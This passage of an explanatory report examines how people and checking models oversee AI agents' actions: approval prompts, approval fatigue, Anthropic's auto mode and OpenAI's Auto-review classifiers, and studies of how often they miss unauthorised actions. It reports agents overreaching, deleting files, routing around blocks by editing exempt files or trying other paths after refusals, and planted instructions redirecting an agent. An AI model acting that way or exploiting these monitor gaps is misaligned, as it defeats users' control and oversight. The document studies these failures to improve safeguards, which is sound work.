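Sessions lasted about an hour, and the participants might have settled on fixed criteria with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria changed in response to particular outputs, and new outputs keep coming. The study can't settle this because it was small and used a sample task instead of one the participants cared about. Dana probably knows her own folder better than the participants knew the tweets, but the email participant who accepted ".edu" shows that people can also misstate their preferences about something familiar.

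Li and colleagues found no sign that being interviewed shifted people's judgements. They compared the average judgements of interviewed people with those of people who had written a paragraph. They did not track whether individuals changed their criteria while judging cases, so their result need not conflict with the previous point.

If criteria change in this way, it is a mistake to perfect the specification before the user has seen any results. One alternative is to start with concrete examples. Two of Shankar's participants found it helpful to grade some outputs before choosing criteria, and another thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples first. Dana could judge a dozen files from the folder, including awkward ones such as the templates, before the agent moves anything.

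Working in short cycles also helps. The agent could archive ten files, let Dana look at both folders, and correct the specification before archiving the other 402. This is safe because she can move the files back. For deletions or purchases, the early cycles have to use a dry run or made-up cases, such as "Would you accept the blue shoes if the red ones were sold out?"

Finally, the user must be able to revise the specification, and a revision should apply to earlier decisions too. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers who change their marking scheme partway through a pile of exams and have to regrade the ones already marked. If Dana decides after the first ten files that templates should stay, the agent should check whether it has already archived any.

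When people revise their requirements, they may lower their standards to fit what the system produces. The participants who went from "all" to "most" may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. A record of each change and the reason for it would help Dana tell the difference later. The agent may propose changes, but only Dana should be able to approve them, because an agent that can rewrite its own specification can make any result pass.

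## Do people notice when they approve actions one at a time?

A plan or a specification doesn't settle every action, and many harnesses ask the user to approve each of the remaining ones. Dana's agent can't touch a file until she clicks, but she has to read every request, work out what the action would do and compare that with what she wants. She has to do this as well on the fiftieth request as on the first.

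Two experiments from August 2026 measured how often people stop an agent's bad actions when they approve actions one at a time. People stopped about 14 percent in one experiment and about 60 percent in the other. The experiments differed in almost every respect, including what counted as a bad action.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text was fake, so approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

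The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 13.6 percent. They should have refused all of them, so this rate measures how often they caught a planted command, unlike the 3 percent rate at which Claude Code users reject ordinary prompts. Testers refused the command about 17 percent of the time when it came early in a session, and about 5 percent of the time when they had already answered 50 or more prompts.

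Anthropic also tested Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, regardless of how long the session had lasted. Testers approved 800 of the commands that auto mode blocked and refused 6 that it allowed. The other two numbers in the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
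|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If a tester had also reviewed everything that auto mode let through, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. Testers caught 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 percent of those it missed. The missed commands may have looked more harmless to people too, though six cases are too few to be sure.

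### How far to trust the 13.6 percent

The testers had little to lose, because the code was not theirs and the project was not real. Akhawe and Felt (2013) point out in *Alice in Warningland* that laboratory studies of browser security warnings have the same weakness. In one such study, more than 40 percent of participants said that being in the laboratory had influenced them to click past a warning, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. In another, 53 percent of all participants ignored a warning on a bank's website, but only 36 percent of those using their own passwords did.

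Developers protecting their own projects would therefore probably refuse more dangerous commands than the testers, who refused 13.6 percent. But even if they refused three times as many, they would still approve 59 percent.

The figure is harder to interpret for actions that are merely unintended. A tester could refuse a clearly dangerous command without knowing anything about the task. Deleting old files doesn't look alarming when Dana has just told her agent to clear them out, which should make her mistake easier to miss. But she knows what is in the folder, so the word "Invoices" might make her stop where a stranger would approve. The experiment doesn't show which effect is stronger. It also favours auto mode, because Anthropic designed that check to block destructive and irreversible actions, the kind of command planted in the experiment.

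Anthropic published these results in its announcement that auto mode would become the default for most of its subscribers a week later, so it had a reason to want manual approval to look bad. It gives no false alarm rate for the testers or for auto mode in this experiment. It also doesn't say whether the point at which each tester saw the planted command was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who click fastest, and the fall from 17 to 5 percent would partly reflect differences between people. Anthropic calls the participants professional testers in the text but developers in a chart caption, so their experience with such commands is unclear.

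### Eighteen actions in plain language

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people more like Dana, with 113 participants who lived in the United States and did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant as it sorted email, arranged a trip to the airport and tidied up the travel plans over a simulated day. The assistant took 18 actions, which the screen described in plain language, such as "Book your 6:00 AM airport ride for $35". Eleven of the actions were necessary for what the user had requested, and the other seven were overreach.

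One group of 34 people allowed or refused every action. For a second group of 44, a model screened the actions first. It let eight run without a prompt and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The 35 people in the third group first wrote four standing rules, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Under each rule, the assistant would always go ahead, ask first, or never act. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

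The table shows how often participants approved each unrequested action when the assistant asked about it.

| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Asked after model screening | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
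| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The model's screening caught every overreach, but participants approved almost half of the actions it referred to them, so the screening did not stop those actions. The difference between 40 and 46 percent could be due to chance.

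### Rules that say "ask"

The rules group did worst, which is surprising because its members had thought about limits in advance. This was mainly because they had set few limits. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "always" for 10 and "never" for 16, so they still had to make most decisions during the day.

The 67 percent somewhat exaggerates the difference between the groups. A participant who had ruled out reading private messages never got a prompt about them, so the most cautious people are missing from that row of the table. Of all 245 overreaching actions in the rules group, whether or not they led to a prompt, 148 ran (60 percent), which is still well above 40 and 46 percent. Participants personally approved 133 of the 148, and the other 15 ran under an "always" rule.

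Yan also recruited 19 of the 35 people in the rules group later, for that group alone, because random assignment to the three groups had left it too small. These late recruits don't seem to explain the result. Among the people Yan assigned at random, the rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, compared with 20 points less in the full sample. The difference between the rules group and the screening group is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan preregistered the comparison of how much overreach each group blocked, but the comparison of approval rates at the prompt was exploratory.

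Yan can't say why people with rules approved more. Writing a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the matter. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found that people spotted an error less often when the assistant had already asked a clarifying question about that topic. Participants in all three of Yan's groups reported feeling equally in control.

The "never" rules blocked 31 cases of overreach, but they also blocked 11 actions that the user's own requests required. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked nothing the user needed, because every action in that category was overreach. Yet 23 of the 35 chose "ask", since they couldn't have known this in advance. Someone in Dana's position faces the same difficulty if she has to decide about all deletions before seeing one.

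### Failing to notice, or agreeing late

Overreach means going beyond what the user asked for *or allowed*, so a phone call to the airport isn't overreach if the user clicked "allow". The user may have thought the call was a good idea. Yan still counts it as a failure of protection when a user approves an action they didn't ask for.

Most participants seem to have read the prompts, since people who click without looking approve everything at about the same rate. The group that answered every prompt allowed 94 percent of the necessary actions and 40 percent of the unrequested ones. Among the unrequested actions, it allowed most of the airport calls but few of the public posts. Excluding the airport calls, it allowed 32 percent of the unrequested actions.

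Some of the approvals are harder to count as considered consent. Before the simulated day began, Yan had asked participants about similar actions, such as buying an optional pass "you didn't ask for". In the rules group, 56 of the later prompts about overreach concerned a kind of action that the same person had said the assistant should never take. Participants approved 24 of these prompts. They may have changed their minds when they saw the price, which is reasonable for $12. But the wording had changed too. The earlier question described the purchase as unrequested, while the prompt read only "Add $12 travel insurance to your trip", so participants had to remember the original task to notice that it didn't include insurance.

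For Dana, the difference would be whether she would still agree if she understood the action and remembered what she wanted. If the agent asks, "Tell the team the files have moved?", and she says yes, she has made a new decision. If it asks to delete "Invoices/March.pdf" and she says yes without paying attention, she has missed something. By this test, Anthropic's testers either failed to notice the danger to a stranger's computer or didn't care about it. Yan's participants were probably a mixture, so people in the first group failed to notice at most 40 percent of the time, and possibly much less.

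Late consent can still do harm. About a third of the people who answered every prompt ended up with a lounge pass because an assistant had proposed it.

### Approval fatigue

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, all in ordinary English. People who use coding agents answer far more, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes their poor attention to approval fatigue.

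Browser makers faced this problem long before agents existed. Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome displayed in 2013, and found that whether users ignored a warning depended on which warning it was, although many security experts had believed that users ignored them all. Users clicked past only 7 to 23 percent of warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites, but 70 percent of Chrome's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't verify a website's identity.

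Warnings about malicious sites were almost always right, but an SSL warning often meant only that a website was misconfigured. Chrome also repeated the SSL warning on every visit, while Firefox could remember a user's decision. Firefox users clicked past 33 percent of SSL warnings. Akhawe and Felt list several other differences between the browsers that could explain part of the gap. Their better evidence for fatigue comes from within Chrome, where users clicked past the most common SSL error 82 percent of the time and the rarer expired-certificate error 57 percent of the time. Users also dismissed the most common error faster.

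An approval prompt is more like the SSL warning than the malicious-site warning. Nearly all the requests are fine, and the prompt looks the same whether a command lists files or deletes them. Adding a second "Are you sure?" would probably not help much. Firefox users had to click three times to get past an SSL warning, and 84 percent of those who clicked twice also clicked the third time.

People's attention to repeated warnings can fade quickly. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) scanned 22 people's brains while showing them security warnings and ordinary software screenshots six times each. Responses in visual and several other brain areas fell with each repetition, and fell similarly for both kinds of image. The paper also cites earlier studies in which attention dropped after two or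 three exposures. This is only indirect evidence about approving an agent's actions, because participants judged whether each image was common in their experience, not whether to heed a warning, and they saw identical images each time, while the text of an approval prompt changes.

It may still help explain one of Anthropic's results. Testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so fatigue that builds up over 50 prompts can explain only a small part of the failures. If people stop looking after three prompts, or already have the habit from their ordinary work, the testers may already have stopped looking when those early commands appeared.

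Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. As of June 2026, about half of active terminal users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of those rules allow practically anything, since a rule that allows Python allows any program written in Python. Wang and colleagues object that such rules silently widen what the agent may do. A user who clicks "don't ask again" is thinking about the command on the screen, but the rule also covers later commands.

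### Dangers that rarely appear

A fresh and willing reviewer may also miss a bad action because bad actions are rare. Researchers who study visual search call this the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which cutting the share of bags with a forbidden object from 50 to 1 percent made people miss the objects four times as often. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. In real cancer screening and airport baggage checks, targets appear in well under 1 percent of cases, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). One cause of the effect is that people who almost always answer "nothing there" start to give that answer too quickly.

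One dangerous command in a session of 50 prompts is 2 percent of the prompts. In Yan's study, 7 of 18 prompts concerned overreach in the group that saw everything, and 7 of 10 did in the group with model screening. This probably explains part of the difference between Anthropic's catch rate and Yan's. It can't explain why Yan's participants approved the actions they did, because screening made overreach far more common among the prompts and the approval rate did not fall.

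Reading an approval prompt is a different task from looking for a knife in an X-ray image, and nobody seems to have measured the prevalence effect for these prompts directly. If the effect does carry over, then as agents get better and mismatches become rarer, people will stop a smaller share of the mismatches that remain.

### Commands and their effects

Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't help if the prompt leaves out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, ranging from confirmed damage to flaws that nobody had yet exploited. In some reports, agents deleted files that the user had told them to archive, as in Dana's case.

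Zhong and colleagues found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, usually because it showed a command instead of what the command would do to the files. A few reports fall into both groups. These numbers can't show how often prompts fail, because people publish reports about lost files and not about prompts that worked.

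In one example, a user told Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The approval prompt showed a script that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, edits the file and then searches it for both the old and the new word, all to change one word. The prompt also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, the part of the script that edits a file in place. A user who accepted this to save time would have let the agent edit other files in the same way without asking.

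Short commands can be harder to check than long ones. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py, so even an alert user who reads every character can't tell from the command alone what it will do.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fuller prompts help. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a user can notice the problem only if they know what went into the file and remember the restriction.

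Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction. Each volunteer worked with one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 people per kind.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions stopped | Legitimate actions stopped | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, with its file and recipient | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
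| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

In the last version, a sentence above the buttons explained that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor, but didn't say that this was forbidden. Most of the improvement came from adding the facts. Arranging them better may also have helped, but the gain from 67.5 to 75.8 percent could be chance, and there was no gain for violations that depended on a chain of steps.

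The study is small, and people who know that half of the requests may be bad will check more carefully than Dana would. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description, which is a heavy burden at 50 prompts a day. Even so, the rise from 45 to 76 percent suggests that the problem lies partly in the prompt and not only in the person reading it. The rise also fits the change of wording in Yan's study, where the prompt described the action clearly but didn't remind people what they had requested.

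YoloFS, a system by Zhong and colleagues, lets the agent run most commands without asking but holds every change to the files until the user has seen the combined result and accepted it. It interrupts the user only when the agent tries to reach something sensitive, such as a password file, because nobody can undo a leak. Dana would see one list of changes to her folder instead of a series of prompts about commands. She would still have to notice that the invoices were on the list, and YoloFS can't take back an email or a payment.

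### What practitioners do with the prompts

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, about 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee with a deadline three hours away described their approach as "I'm not going to read anything".

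In the survey, 77 percent of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent at requests they didn't expect. This is a sensible way to deal with too many prompts, and it may work well when an agent explicitly asks to delete a drive, as happened to one interviewee. But it depends on people being able to tell at a glance which requests need a closer look, and a request to run `python3 setup.py` would not get one. The results from Anthropic's testers also suggest that people overestimate their own vigilance, although the testers were a different group from the practitioners, who were describing their own work.

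Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. If Dana has allowed the last 30 commands, she may trust the agent, or she may be tired. A harness that learned from her clicks could turn her fatigue into a standing rule. Yan suggests a more cautious version. When a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the system proposes a narrow rule for that person, which the user then confirms. This adds one more prompt, but it is about something the user can judge, and the user has to get it right only once.

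Refusing an action can also fail. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits behind the refusals. Agents are designed to look for alternatives, and users often want them to. But a "deny" button records only that this command may not run. If Dana refuses a command that deletes the invoices, she wants them kept, but an agent that applies her refusal only to that command may look for another way to delete them. Salerno and colleagues want prompts to let users say whether they are refusing the command or its result.

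## Can another model check the action instead?

Auto mode blocked 89 percent of Anthropic's planted commands, while the testers refused 13.6 percent. But deleting Dana's files is wrong only because she wants to keep them, so a model checking the deletion has to compare it with what she asked for.

### What the checking model reads

Many actions never reach auto mode's checking model, the classifier. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

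The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions. The harness removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of the agent's actions, which may contain an attacker's text. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. Given only the actions, it missed the fewest overreaching actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

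Leaving out the results removes evidence the classifier may need. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job with a particular number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that number or made it up. In Dana's case, the classifier would receive her sentence and a command that deletes every file last changed in 2025, but not the list of 412 files, so its input might never include the word "Invoices". Anthropic has since filled one such gap. Before the agent runs a command that could discard uncommitted changes to code, the harness checks whether there are any and includes the answer in the classifier's input.

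### How it judges what the user authorised

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly stopped 8.5 percent, and the two together wrongly stopped 0.4 percent. The second stage also releases some actions that the first was right to flag. On 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6 percent and the two together missed 17 percent.

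By default, Anthropic treats whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, asking "Can we fix this?" doesn't authorise a fix. In another of the company's examples, which is close to Dana's, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

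A user can clear most blocks by naming the action, but a few stay in place whatever the user says. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, but "force-push this branch" does. A user can also add limits. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier should block pushes that it would otherwise allow, until the user lifts the limit. But it rereads such limits from the conversation each time, so compaction can erase them for both the agent and the classifier, as could have happened to Yue's instruction to wait. Compaction doesn't erase a rule in the settings file.

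When one agent delegates a task to another, the first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so anything that agent asks for looks authorised. The classifier therefore separately checks the delegated task against the user's request before the second agent starts.

In Dana's case, the default rules block the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. "Clear out" isn't an explicit request to delete permanently, so auto mode should stop the deletion even without any information about invoices.

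### What happens after a refusal

When auto mode refuses an action, it sends the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer path rather than a way around the block. Dana's agent might then archive the files. The user gets a notification and can approve a retry of the blocked action. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the user. In runs with no user present, the action stays blocked and the agent carries on.

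A false alarm therefore usually costs the agent another attempt and doesn't interrupt the user.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar system for Codex, in which a second agent answers approval requests in the user's place. The table compares the two systems.

| | Auto mode (Claude Code) | Auto-review (Codex) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it checks | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the working folder | Requests to do something the sandbox or the approval settings don't already allow |
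| What the checker reads | User's messages, standing instructions, agent's actions | User's messages, agent's visible messages, its actions and their results |
| When it stops the agent | 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| If the user overrides a refusal | The agent may try again | The agent may try that exact action once more, and Auto-review checks it again |

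Auto-review can also look things up, though it rarely does. Neither checker reads the agent's hidden reasoning. OpenAI lets the reviewer approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough.

The first row matters most for Dana. If her shared folder is inside the area where Codex may write, Codex can delete the invoices without any review. Otherwise, it has to request permission, and Auto-review checks the deletion.

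*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of auto-review's use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The system seldom interrupted people, but these numbers don't measure how many of the 9,993 actions it allowed were ones the users wanted. The reviewer refused 90.3 percent of invented cases of overreach.

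### Flagged sessions from May and June 2026

Anthropic has also compared auto mode with manual approval in real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scores 0 and deleting rows from a production database scores 7. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

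These users chose their mode rather than being randomly assigned to one, and auto mode was not yet the default. People working on production databases, where mistakes could do more serious harm, may well have kept manual approval, which Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes. Other differences could favour manual approval in the comparison. For example, auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which leaves more time for something to go wrong.

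The percentages are also shares of *flagged* sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 24 of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all 24 in each mode. If they flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it compared or how often sessions in each mode were flagged.

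Finally, the grading model had to judge whether the user had asked for the action, which is also what auto mode gets wrong most often. If the grader accepts the same loose evidence of consent, it will count some of the harm that auto mode let through as authorized. The comparison still gives some reason to think that auto mode does no worse than manual approval as people actually use it, but it can't establish that auto mode cut serious harm by more than half.

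### AmPermBench

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that leave the limits of the user's permission unclear. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts covering four tasks: cancelling computing jobs, deleting stored files, deleting code branches and restarting services. The prompts vary in how precisely they identify the target, how much the action could affect, and whether the system is for development or production.

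For each prompt, Ji and colleagues listed what the agent was allowed to change. A model then checked every action against that list, and its verdict differed from a human's on 6 of 50 sampled actions. The table shows what happened to the 253 agent actions that changed something. Some of its counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Authorised | Not authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 22 | 27 |
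| Classifier allowed it | 47 | 64 |
| Never reached the classifier | 42 | 51 |
| Total | 111 | 142 |

Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, or 81 percent. Of the 253 actions, 93 never reached the classifier because they were edits to files in the project folder. For example, when an agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored object, it often edited the file that listed the objects. Of the 93 edits, 51 were unauthorised, so even a perfect classifier would have missed 36 percent of the unauthorised actions. Anthropic exempts such edits because programmers can review them later in the project's history. Later review is less reassuring when the file controls a running system. According to the current documentation, auto mode still exempts most edits in the working folder.

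The classifier also did badly on the actions it checked. It blocked 30 percent of the unauthorised ones and 32 percent of the authorised ones, so a block was almost no evidence that an action was unauthorised. The 32 percent figure is partly due to agents retrying blocked restarts one at a time, with each retry counted as a new false alarm.

Ji and colleagues think the classifier responded more to the size of an operation than to whether the user had permitted its target. It missed 94 percent of unauthorised actions in the prompts where the possible effects were narrowest and 78 percent where they were widest, though the mix of jobs also differed between these groups. Its miss rate was somewhat lower in production systems than in development systems, but its false alarm rate rose from 9 to 35 percent.

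These results come from the April 2026 version, tested with one agent model and a single run of each prompt. Anthropic has since changed the default classifier model and added rules, including one against deleting things that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, so the miss rate may be much lower now.

### Why auto mode can catch 89 percent and miss 81 percent

The two tests used different versions of auto mode, but they also gave it different tasks. When a command is clearly destructive, most of the evidence is in its text, but a command that deletes one old branch looks harmless, and whether it is right depends on which branch the user meant.

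Anthropic's 52 real actions fall between the two. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) without mentioning force-pushing. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

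A checker's overall catch rate therefore depends on the mix of bad actions it checks. Suppose it catches 89 percent of the clearly destructive ones and 30 percent of those that are wrong because the user meant something else. If the two kinds are equally common, it catches about 60 percent overall. If only a tenth are clearly destructive, it catches about 36 percent. Dana's agent is more likely to misunderstand her than to try to wipe the computer, so the rate in her case is probably closer to 36 percent.

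### Showing the checker more

A checker often can't tell from a command what it will do, just as a person can't with `python3 setup.py`. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which runs whatever clean-up steps a project's Makefile contains. In one project it deletes files that the computer can rebuild, and in another it deletes the source code.

The CAPER system runs the agent's command in a sandbox with no network access, records what changes, and gives the checking model a short report. If the model approves, the harness keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the previous state.

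Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with auto mode inside Claude Code, using the same agent and checking model for both, neither of them Anthropic's. Of 682 tasks, 14.8 percent ended in harm with auto mode's own check and 10.0 percent with CAPER. In 275 of these tasks, somebody had planted instructions for the agent to find, so not all of the harm came from misunderstanding the user.

A second set of tasks came in pairs that looked identical from outside, but one task had a harmful tool and the other a harmless one. CAPER's checking model blocked the command in 61.8 percent of the harmless tasks without the report and in 1.0 percent with it. When the model predicted the effects instead, it reduced harm about as well as the report did, but still blocked the command in 61.8 percent of the harmless tasks.

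For Dana, such a report would list "Invoices/March.pdf" among the deleted files. Like YoloFS, CAPER can't take back an email, and its report wouldn't show whether she wants the file.

A checker also does better when the permission is in writing. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight checkers on 40 operations, each in two situations with valid permission and two without. A refund, for instance, is allowed while an employee has authority to issue refunds and forbidden after someone withdraws that authority. Two checkers were right in all 160 cases. Three others allowed the operation in 6 to 17 of the 80 forbidden cases and refused it in 8 to 15 of the 80 permitted ones.

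Current models can therefore apply a permission that someone has written down. AmPermBench is harder because the checker has to infer the scope of the permission from a loose request.

Adding another checker doesn't necessarily help. On 1,215 requests taken from public examples of access policies, the best checker made one wrong approval. A second checker caught that error but also refused 171 permitted requests that the first had allowed. Jing and colleagues also show that a high block rate can be misleading. In one run, a small model stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of them only because the harness couldn't read its answer.

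### What the user never said

Suppose Dana and another office manager each type Dana's sentence, with nothing else in the conversation. Dana wants the files archived, but the other manager wants them destroyed. The checker receives the same text both times, so it has no basis for treating the two requests differently. If 80 percent of the people who write this sentence want deletion, a checker that can only allow or block the deletion will be wrong for at least 20 percent of them, however capable it is. As with `make clean`, the checker is missing a fact it needs, but here that fact is what Dana wants, which a sandbox can't reveal.

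The checker may also misread the user in the same way as the agent. Suppose the agent and the checker each misread 20 instructions in 100. If their mistakes are independent, the checker will also misread about 4 of the agent's 20, and can catch the other 16. If they misread the same 20, it will catch none. In Claude Code, both models normally come from Anthropic, so some overlap seems likely. Hiding the agent's explanations from the checker prevents it from picking up the agent's misreading, but doesn't correct a misreading that both models learned in training. None of these studies measured the overlap.

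A good reply to both points is that the checker only needs to detect that Dana hasn't said what she wants, and then somebody can ask her. Anthropic's rule handles "clean up old branches" this way, and Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation in high-risk cases instead of refusing outright. If the checker can have the user asked, as well as allow or block the action, it no longer has to be wrong for 20 percent of people.

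This is much easier than guessing Dana's intent, but AmPermBench and Anthropic's own misses show that the classifier often failed at it by treating a vaguely related request as permission. Even when the classifier notices that the user didn't permit an action, the user may not be asked about it. Auto mode normally sends the refusal to the agent and, according to the documentation, nudges it to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. That works well if the agent archives the files instead, but less well if its next idea is also wrong but looks harmless.

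Users can add a rule that always prompts them before the agent runs certain commands, but the rule can miss a command written in an unusual way. The question also has to be worded so that Dana will answer it well. In Yan's study, a model referred every overreaching action to the participants, who approved almost half of them. Dana is more likely to answer well if the agent asks, "You asked me to clear out these files. Should I delete them permanently?" than if it asks to run `rm`.

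Having another model check the action doesn't help when the user's words seem to cover everything. If Dana writes "archive everything from last year", the agent can archive the team's templates along with the rest. The action fits her words and she can reverse it, so the checker has no reason to flag it as unauthorized. But if the project's standing instructions say that the team uses the templates every week, both the agent and the checker will have that information when she makes the request.

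## When is a check worth the interruption?

A second model can handle most approvals, but someone still has to decide which actions the user should see. Dana might as well sort the folder herself if her agent asks about each of the 412 files, but she could lose the invoices if it never asks.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, proposed a rule for choosing between these options. The example was LookOut, an assistant that read the user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could open the calendar, ask the user, or do nothing. It chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. If *g* is the probability that the user wants the action, then:

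expected utility of acting = *g* × (value of acting if the user wants it) + (1 − *g*) × (value of acting if the user doesn't)

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form.

In the earlier example, Dana lost 100 minutes if the agent wrongly deleted her files, 5 if it wrongly archived them, and 2 if it asked her. On a scale where 1 means no loss and 0 means a loss of 100 minutes, with archiving as the cautious option, the values are:

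| | If Dana wants deletion | If Dana wants the files kept | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1 | 0 | *g* |
| Archive | 0.95 | 1 | 1 − 0.05*g* |
| Ask | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The agent should archive the files if *g* is below 0.4, ask the user if it is between 0.4 and 0.98, and delete them if it is above 0.98.

These thresholds depend on how busy Dana is. If she is preparing for a client meeting and would lose 4 minutes to a question, the agent should ask only if *g* is between 0.8 and 0.96. If she would lose 5 minutes, the agent should never ask. Horvitz likewise argued that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else. LookOut waited longer before offering help with long emails, because people took longer to read them.

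### When the reviewer can miss the mistake

The calculation for Dana assumes that she answers correctly. An approval prompt may not prevent a mistake even if she answers it, so its value also depends on the catch rate. Let *p* be the chance that the action is a mismatch, *d* the catch rate, *L* the loss that stopping a mismatch averts, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, it is *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, plus the cost *c*. The check therefore pays when:

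*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The cost includes false alarms:

*c* = time to answer + (1 − *p*) × false alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

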